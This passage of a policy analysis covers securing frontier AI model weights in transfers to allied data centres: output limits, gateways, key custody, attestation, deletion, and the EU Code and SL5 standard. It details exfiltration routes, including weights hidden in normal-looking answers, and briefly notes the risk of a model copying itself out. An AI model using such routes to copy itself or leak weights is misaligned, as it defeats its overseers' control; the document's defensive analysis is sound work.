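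Some of RAND's other examples are inconsistent. For researchers who run their own code on the weights at SL3, it suggests a total output below 1% of the weights a year, but also a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND also equates 400 kilobytes an hour with about 100 bits a second, but the correct figure is about 890. Anyone using these figures in a contract should redo the arithmetic first.

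### Why a busy service fails the test

A service that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes of text per token, sends 4 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about 2.9 days. That rate is roughly 63 times what the six-month limit allows, even without a safety margin.

The six-month limit would allow about 16,000 tokens a second. If each answer arrives at 50 tokens a second, about 300 people could receive answers at once. RAND's 5% limit would allow about 400 tokens a second, enough for eight people. A small evaluator could work within the six-month limit, and perhaps within RAND's, but a cloud company could not work within either.

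This difference may explain some of the disagreement among the experts RAND interviewed. Some called output limits an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. Both groups could be right if they had different facilities in mind.

A busy service has to send out too much data for a limit on volume to protect the weights, so the rule has to restrict what an interface can carry. Under a rule of this kind, such as BIS's for fast interfaces, the operator must put a gateway between the model and the outside world that accepts only a few kinds of request, such as a question in text, and returns only the model's answer. The operator must move everything else that leaves the facility, including logs, backups and engineers' connections, to separate interfaces with low limits. Its reviewers must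 also consider what happens when someone repeats a permitted request millions of times. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which looks harmless but would eventually reveal the whole model.

RAND warns that many existing tools for debugging and studying models would fail such a review because they give users full access to the weights. An evaluator that depends on these tools would need an isolated room or a strict output limit instead. At SL4, RAND also wants the gateway to run on simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs, so that an intruder cannot easily change what the gateway allows through.

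But a gateway that checks only whether an answer looks like text can still let weights through. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker who controls the server behind the gateway could hide weights in ordinary-looking answers. It estimates that a one-terabyte model could leave in about a day from a service that sends a terabyte of traffic daily. To prevent this, it proposes that a separate, trusted machine repeat the model's calculations and check whether the model would have produced those answers. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. At that rate, extracting the one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days.

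This is a large improvement, but the theft takes 200 days only if the thief needs the whole terabyte. With RAND's tenfold margin, it takes about 20 days. The checking machine also has to run the model, so the operator has to protect another copy of the weights.

### How long extraction should take

Rinberg and colleagues divide leaks by speed. A very fast leak is over before anyone can react. One that lasts days or weeks gives a response team time to find it and cut the connection. A leak that lasts months or years may finish only after the model has lost its value.

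If the operator can reliably notice a theft and disconnect the server within an hour, an extraction time of one week may be plenty. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, so that a theft would show up as unusual traffic that it could block. The company called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. To set the limits, it had to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

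A patient thief can avoid setting off an alarm by extracting the weights slowly. To protect against this, extraction below the alarm rate must take longer than the weights are worth keeping secret, which is roughly until anyone can download an equally good model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This estimate uses an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap was about the same size as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was about three months.

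The lag is longer than the four-month average for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Cyber capabilities probably matter more to a government deciding whether to let weights leave the country, so it should not rely on the average.

If someone began stealing a new model on the day of its release and needed six months, published models would on average have overtaken it before the theft was complete, and would be about to catch up in cyber capabilities. Six months is therefore a reasonable minimum for a new model, but it leaves almost no room for error. One year would be safer and would halve the permitted rate. With the tenfold margin, the limit for a one-terabyte model would then be 3.2 kilobytes a second.

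The lag may also change during the agreement. Many of the best models with published weights are Chinese, and China's draft export controls could discourage their developers from publishing future ones. A closed model would then keep its value longer. The parties could recalculate the limit every six months, when they review the software part of the threat specification.

An older model needs to be protected for less time. Rivals to a model released nine months ago may already be published, and a thief would gain little from a copy that arrives next year. A lower standard makes sense for a facility that will hold only older models. But an operator that expects to receive each new model should design its network for the newest one, because replacing cables and gateways takes longer than copying a new model to the facility.

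### Dividing the risk among copies

Every additional site gives a thief another chance to steal the same weights. As RAND points out, excellent security at one site does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A developer can therefore set a risk budget, which is the highest chance of theft it will accept across all copies, and divide it among the sites.

If each of *n* sites has the same yearly chance *p* of a theft, and the sites are independent, then:

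chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20 sites each have a 1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep that total to 1%, each site's chance can be only about 0.05%. The example specification for an allied data centre allowed 5% a year. Twenty such data centres would have a 64% chance of at least one theft in a year.

The sites don't need equal shares of the allowed risk. When the risks are small, the total is close to their sum, so a developer could allow 0.4% for its largest data centre and about 0.03% for each of the other 19. Adding a site means reducing an existing site's share or accepting a higher total. Closing sites is often easier than making each one 20 times safer. With five sites at 1% each, the chance of at least one theft is about 5%.

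However, the sites are rarely independent. They may use servers from the same manufacturer, the same management software or the same maintenance company. RAND cites the WannaCry attack, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries through a flaw in widely used software.

Suppose each of the 20 sites has reduced its own risk to 0.05%, but all use the same program, which has a 1% yearly chance of letting an attacker reach the weights. The total risk is then about 2%, twice the budget, even though each site appears to have kept to its share. Hiring more guards at each site would not reduce the risk from the shared program.

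Shared risks can also make the formula overstate the total risk. If each site's 1% came entirely from the same supplier, all 20 sites would fail together or none would, so the total would be 1% instead of 18%. The developer should therefore list what the sites have in common and count each shared supplier or program once, as a separate item in the budget.

A shared flaw also affects the extraction time. An attacker inside all 20 sites could take a different twentieth of the weights from each. At 63 kilobytes a second per site, they could extract a terabyte in about nine days. To keep the total within the one-year limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second, each site could send only about 160 bytes a second, or 14 megabytes a day, which may be too little for a facility's own logs. A developer with many sites will probably have to accept a higher total and rely on detecting the attack at one or more sites.

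### Measured numbers and estimates

Testers can measure output rates and response times directly. Anyone with access to the file can look up its size, and the developer can count its copies if it has kept good records.

The probability of theft, such as the 5% in the example specification, is only a judgement. A 0.05% yearly chance means an average of one theft every 2,000 years at a single site. Researchers can study the effective size of the weights and their useful life, but a better compression method or an unexpectedly good published model could make their estimates wrong within weeks.

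BIS's guidelines used both kinds of quantity. An inspector could check the 15-minute response but could not verify the required "probability analysis" of attacks just by reading it.

A precise probability can do harm if the parties treat it as a measurement. Suppose a contract allows a probability of 0.05%, and assessors estimate 0.04% for one site and 0.06% for another. The first site passes and the second fails, although the assessors may just have guessed differently. Once a figure is in the contract, people may also stop asking where it came from.

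An assessor can state risk more honestly as a range than as a single figure. They might say that a site's yearly risk is between 0.1% and 1%, and explain what would raise or lower it. Even rough figures help a developer compare its options. For example, cutting the number of sites from 20 to five reduces the total risk by about 70%, whether the risk per site is 1% or 2%.

A contract's binding limits should therefore be the ones a tester can check: the facility's total output rate, the response times and the number of copies. The developer can use its estimate of the probability of theft to decide how strict these limits should be and how many sites to supply. It should record the assumptions behind that estimate so a reviewer can challenge them when the threat changes.

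## What must hold at each step of a transfer?

Suppose a developer sends a one-terabyte model to the allied data centre in the example specification. The attackers are from a foreign intelligence service. They have one employee's help, can hold a courier's package for 48 hours and can spend 30 minutes alone with any one server. The transfer has eight steps, and the agreement can set the required result for each step without naming any equipment.

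| Step | Required result |
|---|---|
| Approval | No single person can start a transfer, and the copy can go only to the approved destination |
| Sealing | Nobody can read the file without its key, and no readable copy remains on the machine that sealed it |
| Key custody | No single person or compromised machine can obtain both the sealed file and its key |
| Transit | Anyone who intercepts, delays or records the shipment gets only the sealed file |
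| Receipt | The operator can tell whether it has the exact file the developer sent, and both sides can account for every copy |
| Loading | The key reaches only a machine whose hardware and software the developer has approved |
| Running | Neither staff nor intruders can copy the readable weights out of that machine |
| Deletion or recall | Once the agreement ends or the developer withdraws permission, nobody at the facility can use the weights |

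### Approval

The approval should name the model, the recipient, the site and the purpose, and confirm that the parties have any export licence they need. It should also identify the file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so nobody can use approval for an old model to send the newest one.

The developer could use an export program that runs only with digital signatures from two officers in different departments. This leaves a signed record that an auditor can check years later, and a tester can confirm that the program won't run with only one signature. An administrator who can replace the program might still bypass the signature requirement.

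The developer could keep the only machine that can write weights to a drive in a room with two locks, and give each key to a different person. Entry logs and camera recordings would show who was in the room, but not necessarily what they copied.

### Sealing the file

Developers usually encrypt large files with envelope encryption. The software encrypts the weights with a random data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key, called the key-encryption key. It stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights. Decrypting the weights requires the key-encryption key, which the developer keeps elsewhere.

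A data key is typically 32 bytes long, so a developer that replaces the key-encryption key has to re-encrypt only those 32 bytes instead of a terabyte of weights. The developer should also generate a new data key for each recipient, so that a key stolen from one site doesn't open another site's copy.

The key's small size is also a weakness. At the output limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second calculated earlier, a full copy of the weights would take about ten years to leave the facility, but a 32-byte key would take a hundredth of a second. The limit therefore offers almost no protection if a thief has already copied the sealed file from a courier.

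The machine that seals the file has to read the weights first. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes two ways to protect the weights during this step. The developer can tighten security on the servers that finish and seal the model, then destroy the readable copy immediately. Deletion logs and an inspection of the drives provide evidence that the copy was destroyed. Alternatively, the developer can do the final training and sealing inside a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor described earlier. The processor can then sign a statement identifying the software that handled the weights.

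Signed statements are better evidence than deletion logs, because an administrator can copy a file before deleting it. But neither covers copies made elsewhere, such as backups.

### Who holds the key

The developer can split a key so that no single person has it. To do this, the developer generates a random number as long as the key, gives it to one holder, and gives another holder the result of combining it with the key. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key. If either holder loses their part, nobody can open the file.

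A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids this problem. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and curves instead of lines when more than two people must combine their points to recover the key.

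Suppose any three of five holders can rebuild the key, and an attacker has a 2% chance each year of getting any one holder's part. If these chances are independent, the attacker's chance of getting at least three parts is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

With a single holder it would be 2%. The five-holder arrangement also works if two people lose their parts. But the calculation does not hold if all five keep their parts in the same office safe.

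Rebuilding the key puts all of it on one machine, where an intruder could copy it. Threshold cryptography avoids this by having each holder's device do part of the decryption, so the full key never exists in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include threshold cryptography starting at the third of their five levels for protecting research secrets.

The developer could instead use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that keeps the key inside and performs decryption on request. The device logs each use, and the developer can set it to require approval from several people. An assessor can test the device by requesting decryption with too few approvals and by trying to export the key. For a split key, the evidence is a witnessed record of who received each part and a test showing that decryption fails with too few parts.

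Where the device or key service sits also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- **The cloud provider's key service.** This is the easiest to set up. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change one access policy and decrypt the weights.
- **The developer's own machine.** The cloud account no longer controls the key, but the developer has to build a secure service and protect its connection to the recipient.
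- **Inside the protected environment that runs the model.** The key never leaves it. This is hard to build with some current products, which have no permanent storage there.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring the last option, in which the key exists only on the recipient's machine. This option protects best against theft but makes recall harder, because the developer can't withdraw the key.

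### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers often judge hardware security modules by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for products that encrypt data and protect keys. Its four levels cover software, user roles and testing as well as physical protection. atsec's *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019), from a company that tests such products, summarises the physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection | What it means for someone alone with the device |
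|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts | Nothing in particular stops them opening it |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows tampering | They may get in, but should leave marks |
| 3 | A strong case or coating, and a response when someone opens a cover or door | Opening the cover should make the device erase its keys |
| 4 | A surrounding layer that detects tampering, and protection against deliberately caused faults | Drilling through the side should make it erase them too |

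The upper levels also have stricter rules for entering a key in parts. According to atsec's *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024), Levels 3 and 4 require a protected channel for this, and Level 4 requires more than one proof of identity.

NIST, the US standards institute, calls the levels "qualitative". Unlike the rating on a safe, they don't specify how many minutes a device will resist a given set of tools. *AI Security Priorities* adds that the standard was not designed explicitly for state-backed attackers. A Level 3 certificate is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the device would withstand 30 minutes of attack by a specialist from an intelligence service.

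The certificate also covers only the device. A Level 4 module will still decrypt the weights for an intruder who has gained the right permissions, so an assessor has to check who can change those permissions.

Buyers should also check the version of the standard, because an agreement that requires only "FIPS Level 3" doesn't specify one. Under NIST's timetable, certificates for the older FIPS 140-2 move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and new systems should no longer rely on them.

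### Transit and receipt

A developer that sends weights over a network at 10 gigabits a second can move a terabyte in about 13 minutes, but it would have to lift its own limit on outgoing data, and a thief could then take the weights out just as fast. Shipping the weights on drives lets the developer keep the limit in place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit.

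If the developer does use a network, it can put two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, so that someone who finds a flaw in one would still have to break the other. The evidence would be the devices' certificates and a test confirming that traffic captured on the outside line is unreadable. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even this is enough over long distances against the strongest attackers.

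A developer that sends a drive needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the drive and when. The developer packs the drive in a tamper-evident bag with a numbered seal, and each person checks and records the number at handover. If the drive spends 48 hours somewhere unexpected, the gap should appear in the record.

A package with an intact seal may still have been opened, because intelligence services have long practised opening and resealing packages without visible damage. The secrecy of the weights therefore depends on the encryption. The seal and the record mainly help the parties notice delay, substitution or tampering with the drive.

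The developer should send the key only after the operator confirms receipt of the encrypted drive. If the drive is lost or its seal is broken, the developer can destroy the key and send a new copy of the weights encrypted with a different key. A thief could not read the data on the original drive, so the developer would lose only the hardware.

When the drive arrives, two employees can compare its seal number with the one the developer sent separately, connect the drive to an isolated computer and calculate the file's hash. Their signed record shows that the file matches the one the developer sent, if at least one of them is honest. The computer must be isolated because someone may have altered the drive to attack whatever it is plugged into.

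A digital signature lets the receiving machine check the model for changes itself. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes encrypting and signing the model as a container image, a standard package for delivering software. The machine rejects the package if anyone has changed it, and can return a signed receipt. But the receipt covers only the file that reached the machine, so the operator still has to account for the drive, any backups and any spare copies.

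### Loading after remote attestation

Read literally, the key custody rule makes it impossible to run the model, because the machine that runs it needs both the sealed file and the key. The agreement must therefore make an exception for a machine the developer has approved. It is difficult to confirm from another country that the machine requesting the key is the approved one.

Confidential computing addresses this by running the model in a trusted execution environment and using remote attestation to check that environment from a distance. As the machine starts, it calculates hashes of its software. The processor signs these with a secret key that it holds, and the developer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the developer can then release the key:

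1. The developer's key service holds the key-encryption key.
2. The protected environment opens an encrypted connection to the service.
3. It sends the encrypted data key and the signed attestation, which includes a temporary public key.
4. The service checks the attestation, decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.

Only the protected environment has the private key that matches the temporary public key, so the operator's administrators can forward the message but can't read it. The service should also require a new random number in each attestation. Otherwise an attacker could resend an old attestation from before the machine was compromised.

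NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes a design that closely matches this transfer. The developer delivers an encrypted model to a customer's site, and a key service releases the decryption key only after checking the processor, the software and the accelerators. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using its Blackwell accelerators to protect closed weights on customers' premises. Both sources come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and neither is an independent test of whether the protection works.

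Attestation need not slow the service much. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open prototype built on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 accelerators, cut its main attestation delay to a few milliseconds per request by reusing recent results.

A developer that doesn't want to rely on attestation can send two employees with the key. They inspect the server, install the approved software from their own drive, and each enter part of the key. This works with many kinds of server and produces a signed inspection record. But the employees could miss a hidden device, and they may have to return whenever the server restarts. This would probably cost too much for a data centre with hundreds of servers.

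### Approved software can still leak the weights

A matching hash shows only that the machine started the expected program. If that program has a flaw that lets an intruder read the weights, the attestation will still be valid.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone with something to protect to be able to inspect the program's source code. They also warn that the finished program may not match that code. Their preferred solution includes a reproducible build, in which two parties separately turn the same code into a program and check that the results are identical. If the parties can't do this, they can analyse the finished program, though that takes more work and may miss something.

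The tools that build the program need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk whose speakers found that build software for one kind of protected environment downloaded tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have altered the tools before anyone calculated a hash.

### Running the model

Protection has to extend from the main processor to the accelerators, which do most of the computation. Some accelerators can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them in their own protected memory. Others have to be attached to a protected environment on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this second arrangement is not fully secure, because the weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. Their design also doesn't cover the links between accelerators, which the operator has to protect separately.

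Once all these measures are in place, the evidence is a fresh attestation from each machine at regular intervals and the results of attempts to read the weights with administrator rights.

The operator could instead use ordinary servers inside a locked cage that only the developer's employees may enter. The developer would hold the administrator accounts. If anyone broke in, an alarm would cut the power, which would clear the unencrypted weights and keys from memory. Entry logs, alarm tests and measured break-in times would show how well this works. This approach depends much less on the chip maker but much more on guards and a few employees abroad.

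Neither arrangement stops weights from leaving in answers that the model is allowed to send, so both still need the gateway and output limits.

### What attestation depends on

A developer that relies on attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. If the chip maker's signing keys leak, an attacker could build a fake machine that passes every check, and the developer's service would send it the decryption key. The chip maker's government might also be able to demand the company's cooperation.

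Often, more than one company is involved. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a service from the Canadian AI developer, lists the makers of the processor and the accelerator, their internal software, and the service that checks attestations. That last service is Intel Trust Authority, which Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* calls independent, although Intel also makes some of the processors Cohere uses. *OpenPcc* spreads trust among parties a user can verify separately, though it still runs on Intel and NVIDIA chips.

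The machine also has to be protected from physical attacks. Cohere excludes attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing a chip or measuring its power use, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial makers generally don't promise to resist physical attacks. Researchers have published several attacks that extracted secrets from commercial trusted execution environments, some by connecting equipment to the machine.

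This is a serious problem for the worked transfer, because the attackers can spend 30 minutes alone with a server. Confidential computing protects well against a curious administrator or an intruder on the network. To meet this specification, the operator would also need an enclosure that resists attack for more than 30 minutes or erases the keys when someone opens it.

### Deletion and recall

When the agreement ends, the developer can destroy the key-encryption key, which makes every sealed copy that depends on it unreadable, including forgotten backups and a drive left in a courier's warehouse. The key service's log shows when the developer destroyed the key and that nobody obtained it afterwards. FIPS 140-3 includes rules on erasing keys, although atsec notes that a Level 1 product may leave some of the erasure to a written procedure.

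A running model doesn't need the key again until it restarts. To recall it, the developer can have the approved software stop unless it receives a newly signed permission every 24 hours. If the developer refuses to renew the permission, the operator loses access within a day. The operator also loses access whenever the developer's service fails for a day, which a hospital or a defence ministry may not accept. The software can't rely on the server's clock alone to time the 24 hours, because the operator may be able to change the clock.

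The parties can also destroy the drives. The developer sends a witness, who checks each drive's serial number and watches a machine shred it. This is good evidence that those drives are gone.

Nobody can prove remotely that no other copy of the weights exists. An operator that has hidden a second copy can send the same records as one that has deleted its only copy. Attestation can show that approved software erased the weights from one machine, but not what is on a drive that was never connected to it.

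Confidence in a deletion therefore depends on the earlier steps. Destroying the keys is enough if readable weights never left the protected environment, but if an administrator had a chance to copy them earlier, even destroying the keys and shredding the drives cannot rule out a surviving copy. The agreement should require the operator to keep its records of loading and running the weights until the end, because they are the main evidence that deletion worked.

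### What travels with the weights

Besides the weights, the data centre needs the model's architecture, the code that runs it, settings that make it fast on particular chips, and usually some help from the developer's engineers. These can convey techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, including methods for running a trained model faster, more cheaply or with better results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these algorithmic insights and point out that the weights themselves can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

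A stolen model is useful immediately, but a stolen technique can help a competitor with every model it builds afterwards. How much the technique helps depends on whether the competitor has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A cloud company that builds its own models might have all three.

None of the eight steps protects this knowledge well. An engineer can explain a technique in a few sentences, so a limit on output rates doesn't protect it, and nobody can take it back when the agreement ends. In a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found strong agreement that insiders and human spies are among the main risks. They recommend giving people only the information they need.

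The code that runs the model is a harder case. The operator wants to inspect it because the code will handle its customers' data, but the developer may want to hide it because it contains years of work on efficiency. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a generic loading program that everyone can inspect, with the architecture encrypted alongside the weights. A developer could encrypt its fastest code in the same way, but the operator would then have to trust code it can't read.

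The agreement should list everything that goes with the weights and say who may see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organisation may choose a high level of protection for weights and a lower one for insights. For this transfer, the developer could send slower, better-known code and withhold its best methods, but the operator would then need more computing time.

### Secure weight modules

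One proposed device would combine several of these steps. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, recommends developing a secure weight module (SWM), a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. Users could send it requests and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights.

According to the agenda, even the best trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system or general-purpose software. It would store the weights in write-once memory, and fixed connections would keep them separate from users' data. A simpler device should also be easier to check mathematically.

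A hardware security module already does something similar for keys, but it performs small calculations with a 32-byte secret. An SWM would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI accelerator and run large models with little loss of speed. The agenda suggests a target of less than 10%. Its designers would also have to show how little the model's answers reveal about the weights. Decades of research made this possible for keys, but nobody has yet done the equivalent work for AI models.

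The agenda cites estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years. It describes the complete module as "likely several years away from production readiness". Some of its authors work for Irregular and disclose that several recommendations could expand the market for the company's services. Their enthusiasm for more security work therefore warrants some caution, but the agenda does not overstate how ready the device is.

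Even a perfect SWM would not prevent people from training an imitation model on its answers, and someone would still have to control its keys. In current systems, the chip maker usually controls them. A developer and an allied government might each object to that, for different reasons.

### When only one device can meet the result

The table lists the required results without naming products, and at most steps the operator can choose how to achieve them. It can use a courier or a network, and the developer can split a key or keep it in a hardware security module. There are far fewer options when the weights are running in a building whose owner might try to take them.

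Suppose the agreement requires that the owner cannot read the weights even with a month of physical access to the server. Guards would help little because the owner employs them. Vendors of commercial trusted execution environments exclude many of the attacks the owner could attempt from their threat models. If only one company eventually sells an SWM that meets the requirement, every operator has to buy it, so the performance requirement becomes, in practice, a requirement to use that device. The company could then charge what it liked, and a flaw in the device would expose every site at once.

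A requirement's wording can also prescribe hardware from the start. "The weights must remain encrypted in memory" sounds like a result, but it assumes a particular kind of chip and rules out relying on a locked cage instead. "Nobody at the facility can obtain a usable copy" allows either method, as long as the operator can show that its choice works against the specified attackers.

The best reply is that a competitor to the SWM could qualify as soon as it passed the same test, without an amendment to the rule. Even if only one product can meet the requirement today, several companies may sell qualifying devices in a few years, and the prospect of sales gives them a reason to develop one.

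This reply is convincing only if a new supplier knows what it has to prove. *AI Security Priorities* reports that there is still no common standard for checking attestations from different makers' chips. Without an agreed test, an assessor is likely to approve the device that everyone else uses and keep questioning a new one. The agreement should therefore publish the test along with the result, and list the devices that have already passed as examples.

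The requirement should also make clear when no device passes. No commercial product currently appears to meet it for an owner with a month of physical access. In that case, the developer would keep the weights and offer remote access, or send a less valuable model.

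## Do today's AI security standards ask for results or for measures?

A developer drafting a transfer agreement could save effort by citing an existing standard. The developer should first check which attacker the standard specifies, what result it requires, and whether the operator may achieve that result by other means.

### The EU lets developers name the attacker

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for each model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn US export control.

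The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, details how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the Code or show compliance another way. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

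The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires each signatory to write a Security Goal that states which attackers its protection must withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of what the model can do now and what the developer expects it to do later.

The Security Goal therefore has to cover a foreign intelligence service only if the developer expects one to attack. The Code sets no minimum for the attackers' budget, staff or time. One developer could plan for a small criminal gang and a dishonest technician, another for 100 specialists with $10 million, and both would have a Security Goal.

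The developer must describe its goal in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It must also explain how its measures meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's study of weight security. The office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, so it can challenge a weak goal. But the developer can launch the model without waiting for the office to approve the goal.

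### What the Code lists, and when a developer may depart from it

An appendix to the Code sets 25 security objectives and pairs each with at least one measure. These six matter most for a transfer:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold them |
| Prevent access in transit and in storage | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module |
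| Prevent access during use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", in trusted execution environments that can attest to their state |
| Reduce the risk of weights leaving through an interface | Hardening the interface, for example by limiting its output rate |
| Reduce the risk of a model copying itself out | Isolating the model from other systems |
| Find gaps in network and physical access controls | Frequent mock attacks |

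A developer that departs from a listed measure must use an alternative that achieves the same objective, and must justify it in its report. For example, one listed measure is to keep the key in a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in most modern computers. A developer that splits its key among five people instead would have to explain why the attackers in its Security Goal could not get the weights, even though its arrangement may well be safer.

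This resembles the equivalency clause in the lighting rule for nuclear reactors. A developer that adopts every listed measure still has to show that the measures together meet its Security Goal, unlike a builder who followed New Zealand's list of accepted methods.

But how demanding an objective is depends on which attacker the goal specifies. The Code's text on access during use is the same whether the attacker is a curious administrator or the building's owner. It also gives no output rate, response time or acceptable chance of theft, so two developers could read the same objective very differently.

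The Code binds the developer that signs it, but not a company that only hosts the weights. The developer's register of copies has to cover "all devices and locations", so a developer that sends weights to someone else's data centre would need a contract requiring the operator to report where its copies are.

The experts who led the drafting recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and allow emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time for the parts on software, but a developer can update its own Security Goal sooner.

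### When the duty to protect weights ends

Under the Code, a developer must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The developer can't remotely confirm that a copy at another company's site has been deleted, so it would have to rely on destroyed keys and the operator's records.

The duty can also lapse while the weights are still secret. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that downloadable models lag by about four months on average, so the exemption could apply to a new model within half a year.

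The wording is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A published model may be better than the protected one at most tasks but still worse at finding software flaws, where the lag is longer. A cautious developer would keep protecting its weights until published models had caught up on the dangerous abilities too. A transfer agreement should specify which tests determine when security can be relaxed. Otherwise, the operator may relax it as soon as a published model moves ahead in one general ranking.

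### The SL5 Standard fixes the attacker and much of the building

Most US government security rules for computer systems draw on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Many of these controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires organisations to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test this at a frequency they choose. This is a pure performance requirement, with the usual problem that it doesn't specify an attacker and lets an organisation test as rarely as once a decade.

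An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use by filling in some blanks and adding guidance. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026 and updated in June) is an overlay for the buildings, machines and staff that handle frontier models. It has 43 controls in ten families. Organisations that adopt it must plan for attacks by the most capable states carrying out their top-priority operations, and cannot choose weaker attackers.

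This first version covers only what organisations must plan years ahead if they want such protection by 2028 or 2029. Radio shielding, for example, is hard to add to a finished data centre. Chips need even more lead time because the buyer must request security features before the manufacturer finalises the design.

Some controls state a result, while others fix the construction or equipment:

| Subject | What the standard requires | Who chooses the means |
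|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the area that holds the weights | A hardware limit that makes theft take unacceptably long | The organisation sets the rate, but must use hardware |
| Tampering with accelerators | Protection wherever data is unencrypted inside the chip | The organisation, after assessing its risks |
| Programs on accelerators | A compromised host machine can't use approved programs to leak secrets | The organisation, with two methods offered as examples |
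| Radio signals from server racks | Shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or an equivalent | The organisation, if it can match the figure |
| Network links between buildings | Two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers | The standard |
| Entrances | Two interlocking doors with sensors that detect a second person | The standard |
| Staff in secure areas | At least two authorised people present at all times | The standard |

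The shielding control comes closest to a good performance requirement for a component. A reduction of 100 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, and a tester can measure it from outside the rack without knowing how the manufacturer achieved it. But the standard still prescribes a shielded rack, and it lists how strong the shielding must be as an open question.

The output limit is more important, but the standard gives no figure for it. It leaves each organisation to set the rate based on the size of its model and the threat it faces, and lists the threshold as another open question. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave, so a busy service would need other controls.

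Fixed construction rules make some sense against attackers this strong, because a company can't hire a top-tier intelligence service to test its walls. It has little choice but to copy the rules that governments developed for their own classified rooms. These rules are expensive to follow, though, and they suit a new building much better than an existing data centre abroad.

In a few places the standard demands something that nobody can yet do well. It requires organisations to screen incoming data for content designed to manipulate AI models, but acknowledges that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It also says that private companies may need government help to vet staff properly, and leaves open how to screen people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices. A developer sending weights abroad would need to settle that question before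 it could apply the standard.

Other US work is at an earlier stage. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and offers basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal summary, links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that without a consistent standard, operators must treat AI sites like ordinary data centres or improvise. It also favours overlays on SP 800-53.

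### Developers' own policies

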